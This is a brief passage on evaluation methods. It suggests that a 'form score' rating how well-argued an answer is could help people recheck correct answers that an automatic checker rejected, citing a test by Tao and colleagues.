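A form score can also help people find correct answers that the checker rejected. The more flexible matching program in Tao and colleagues' test rejected almost a third of the correct answers. If well-argued answers are more often correct in a particular field, people could start by rechecking the rejected answers with the highest form scores.
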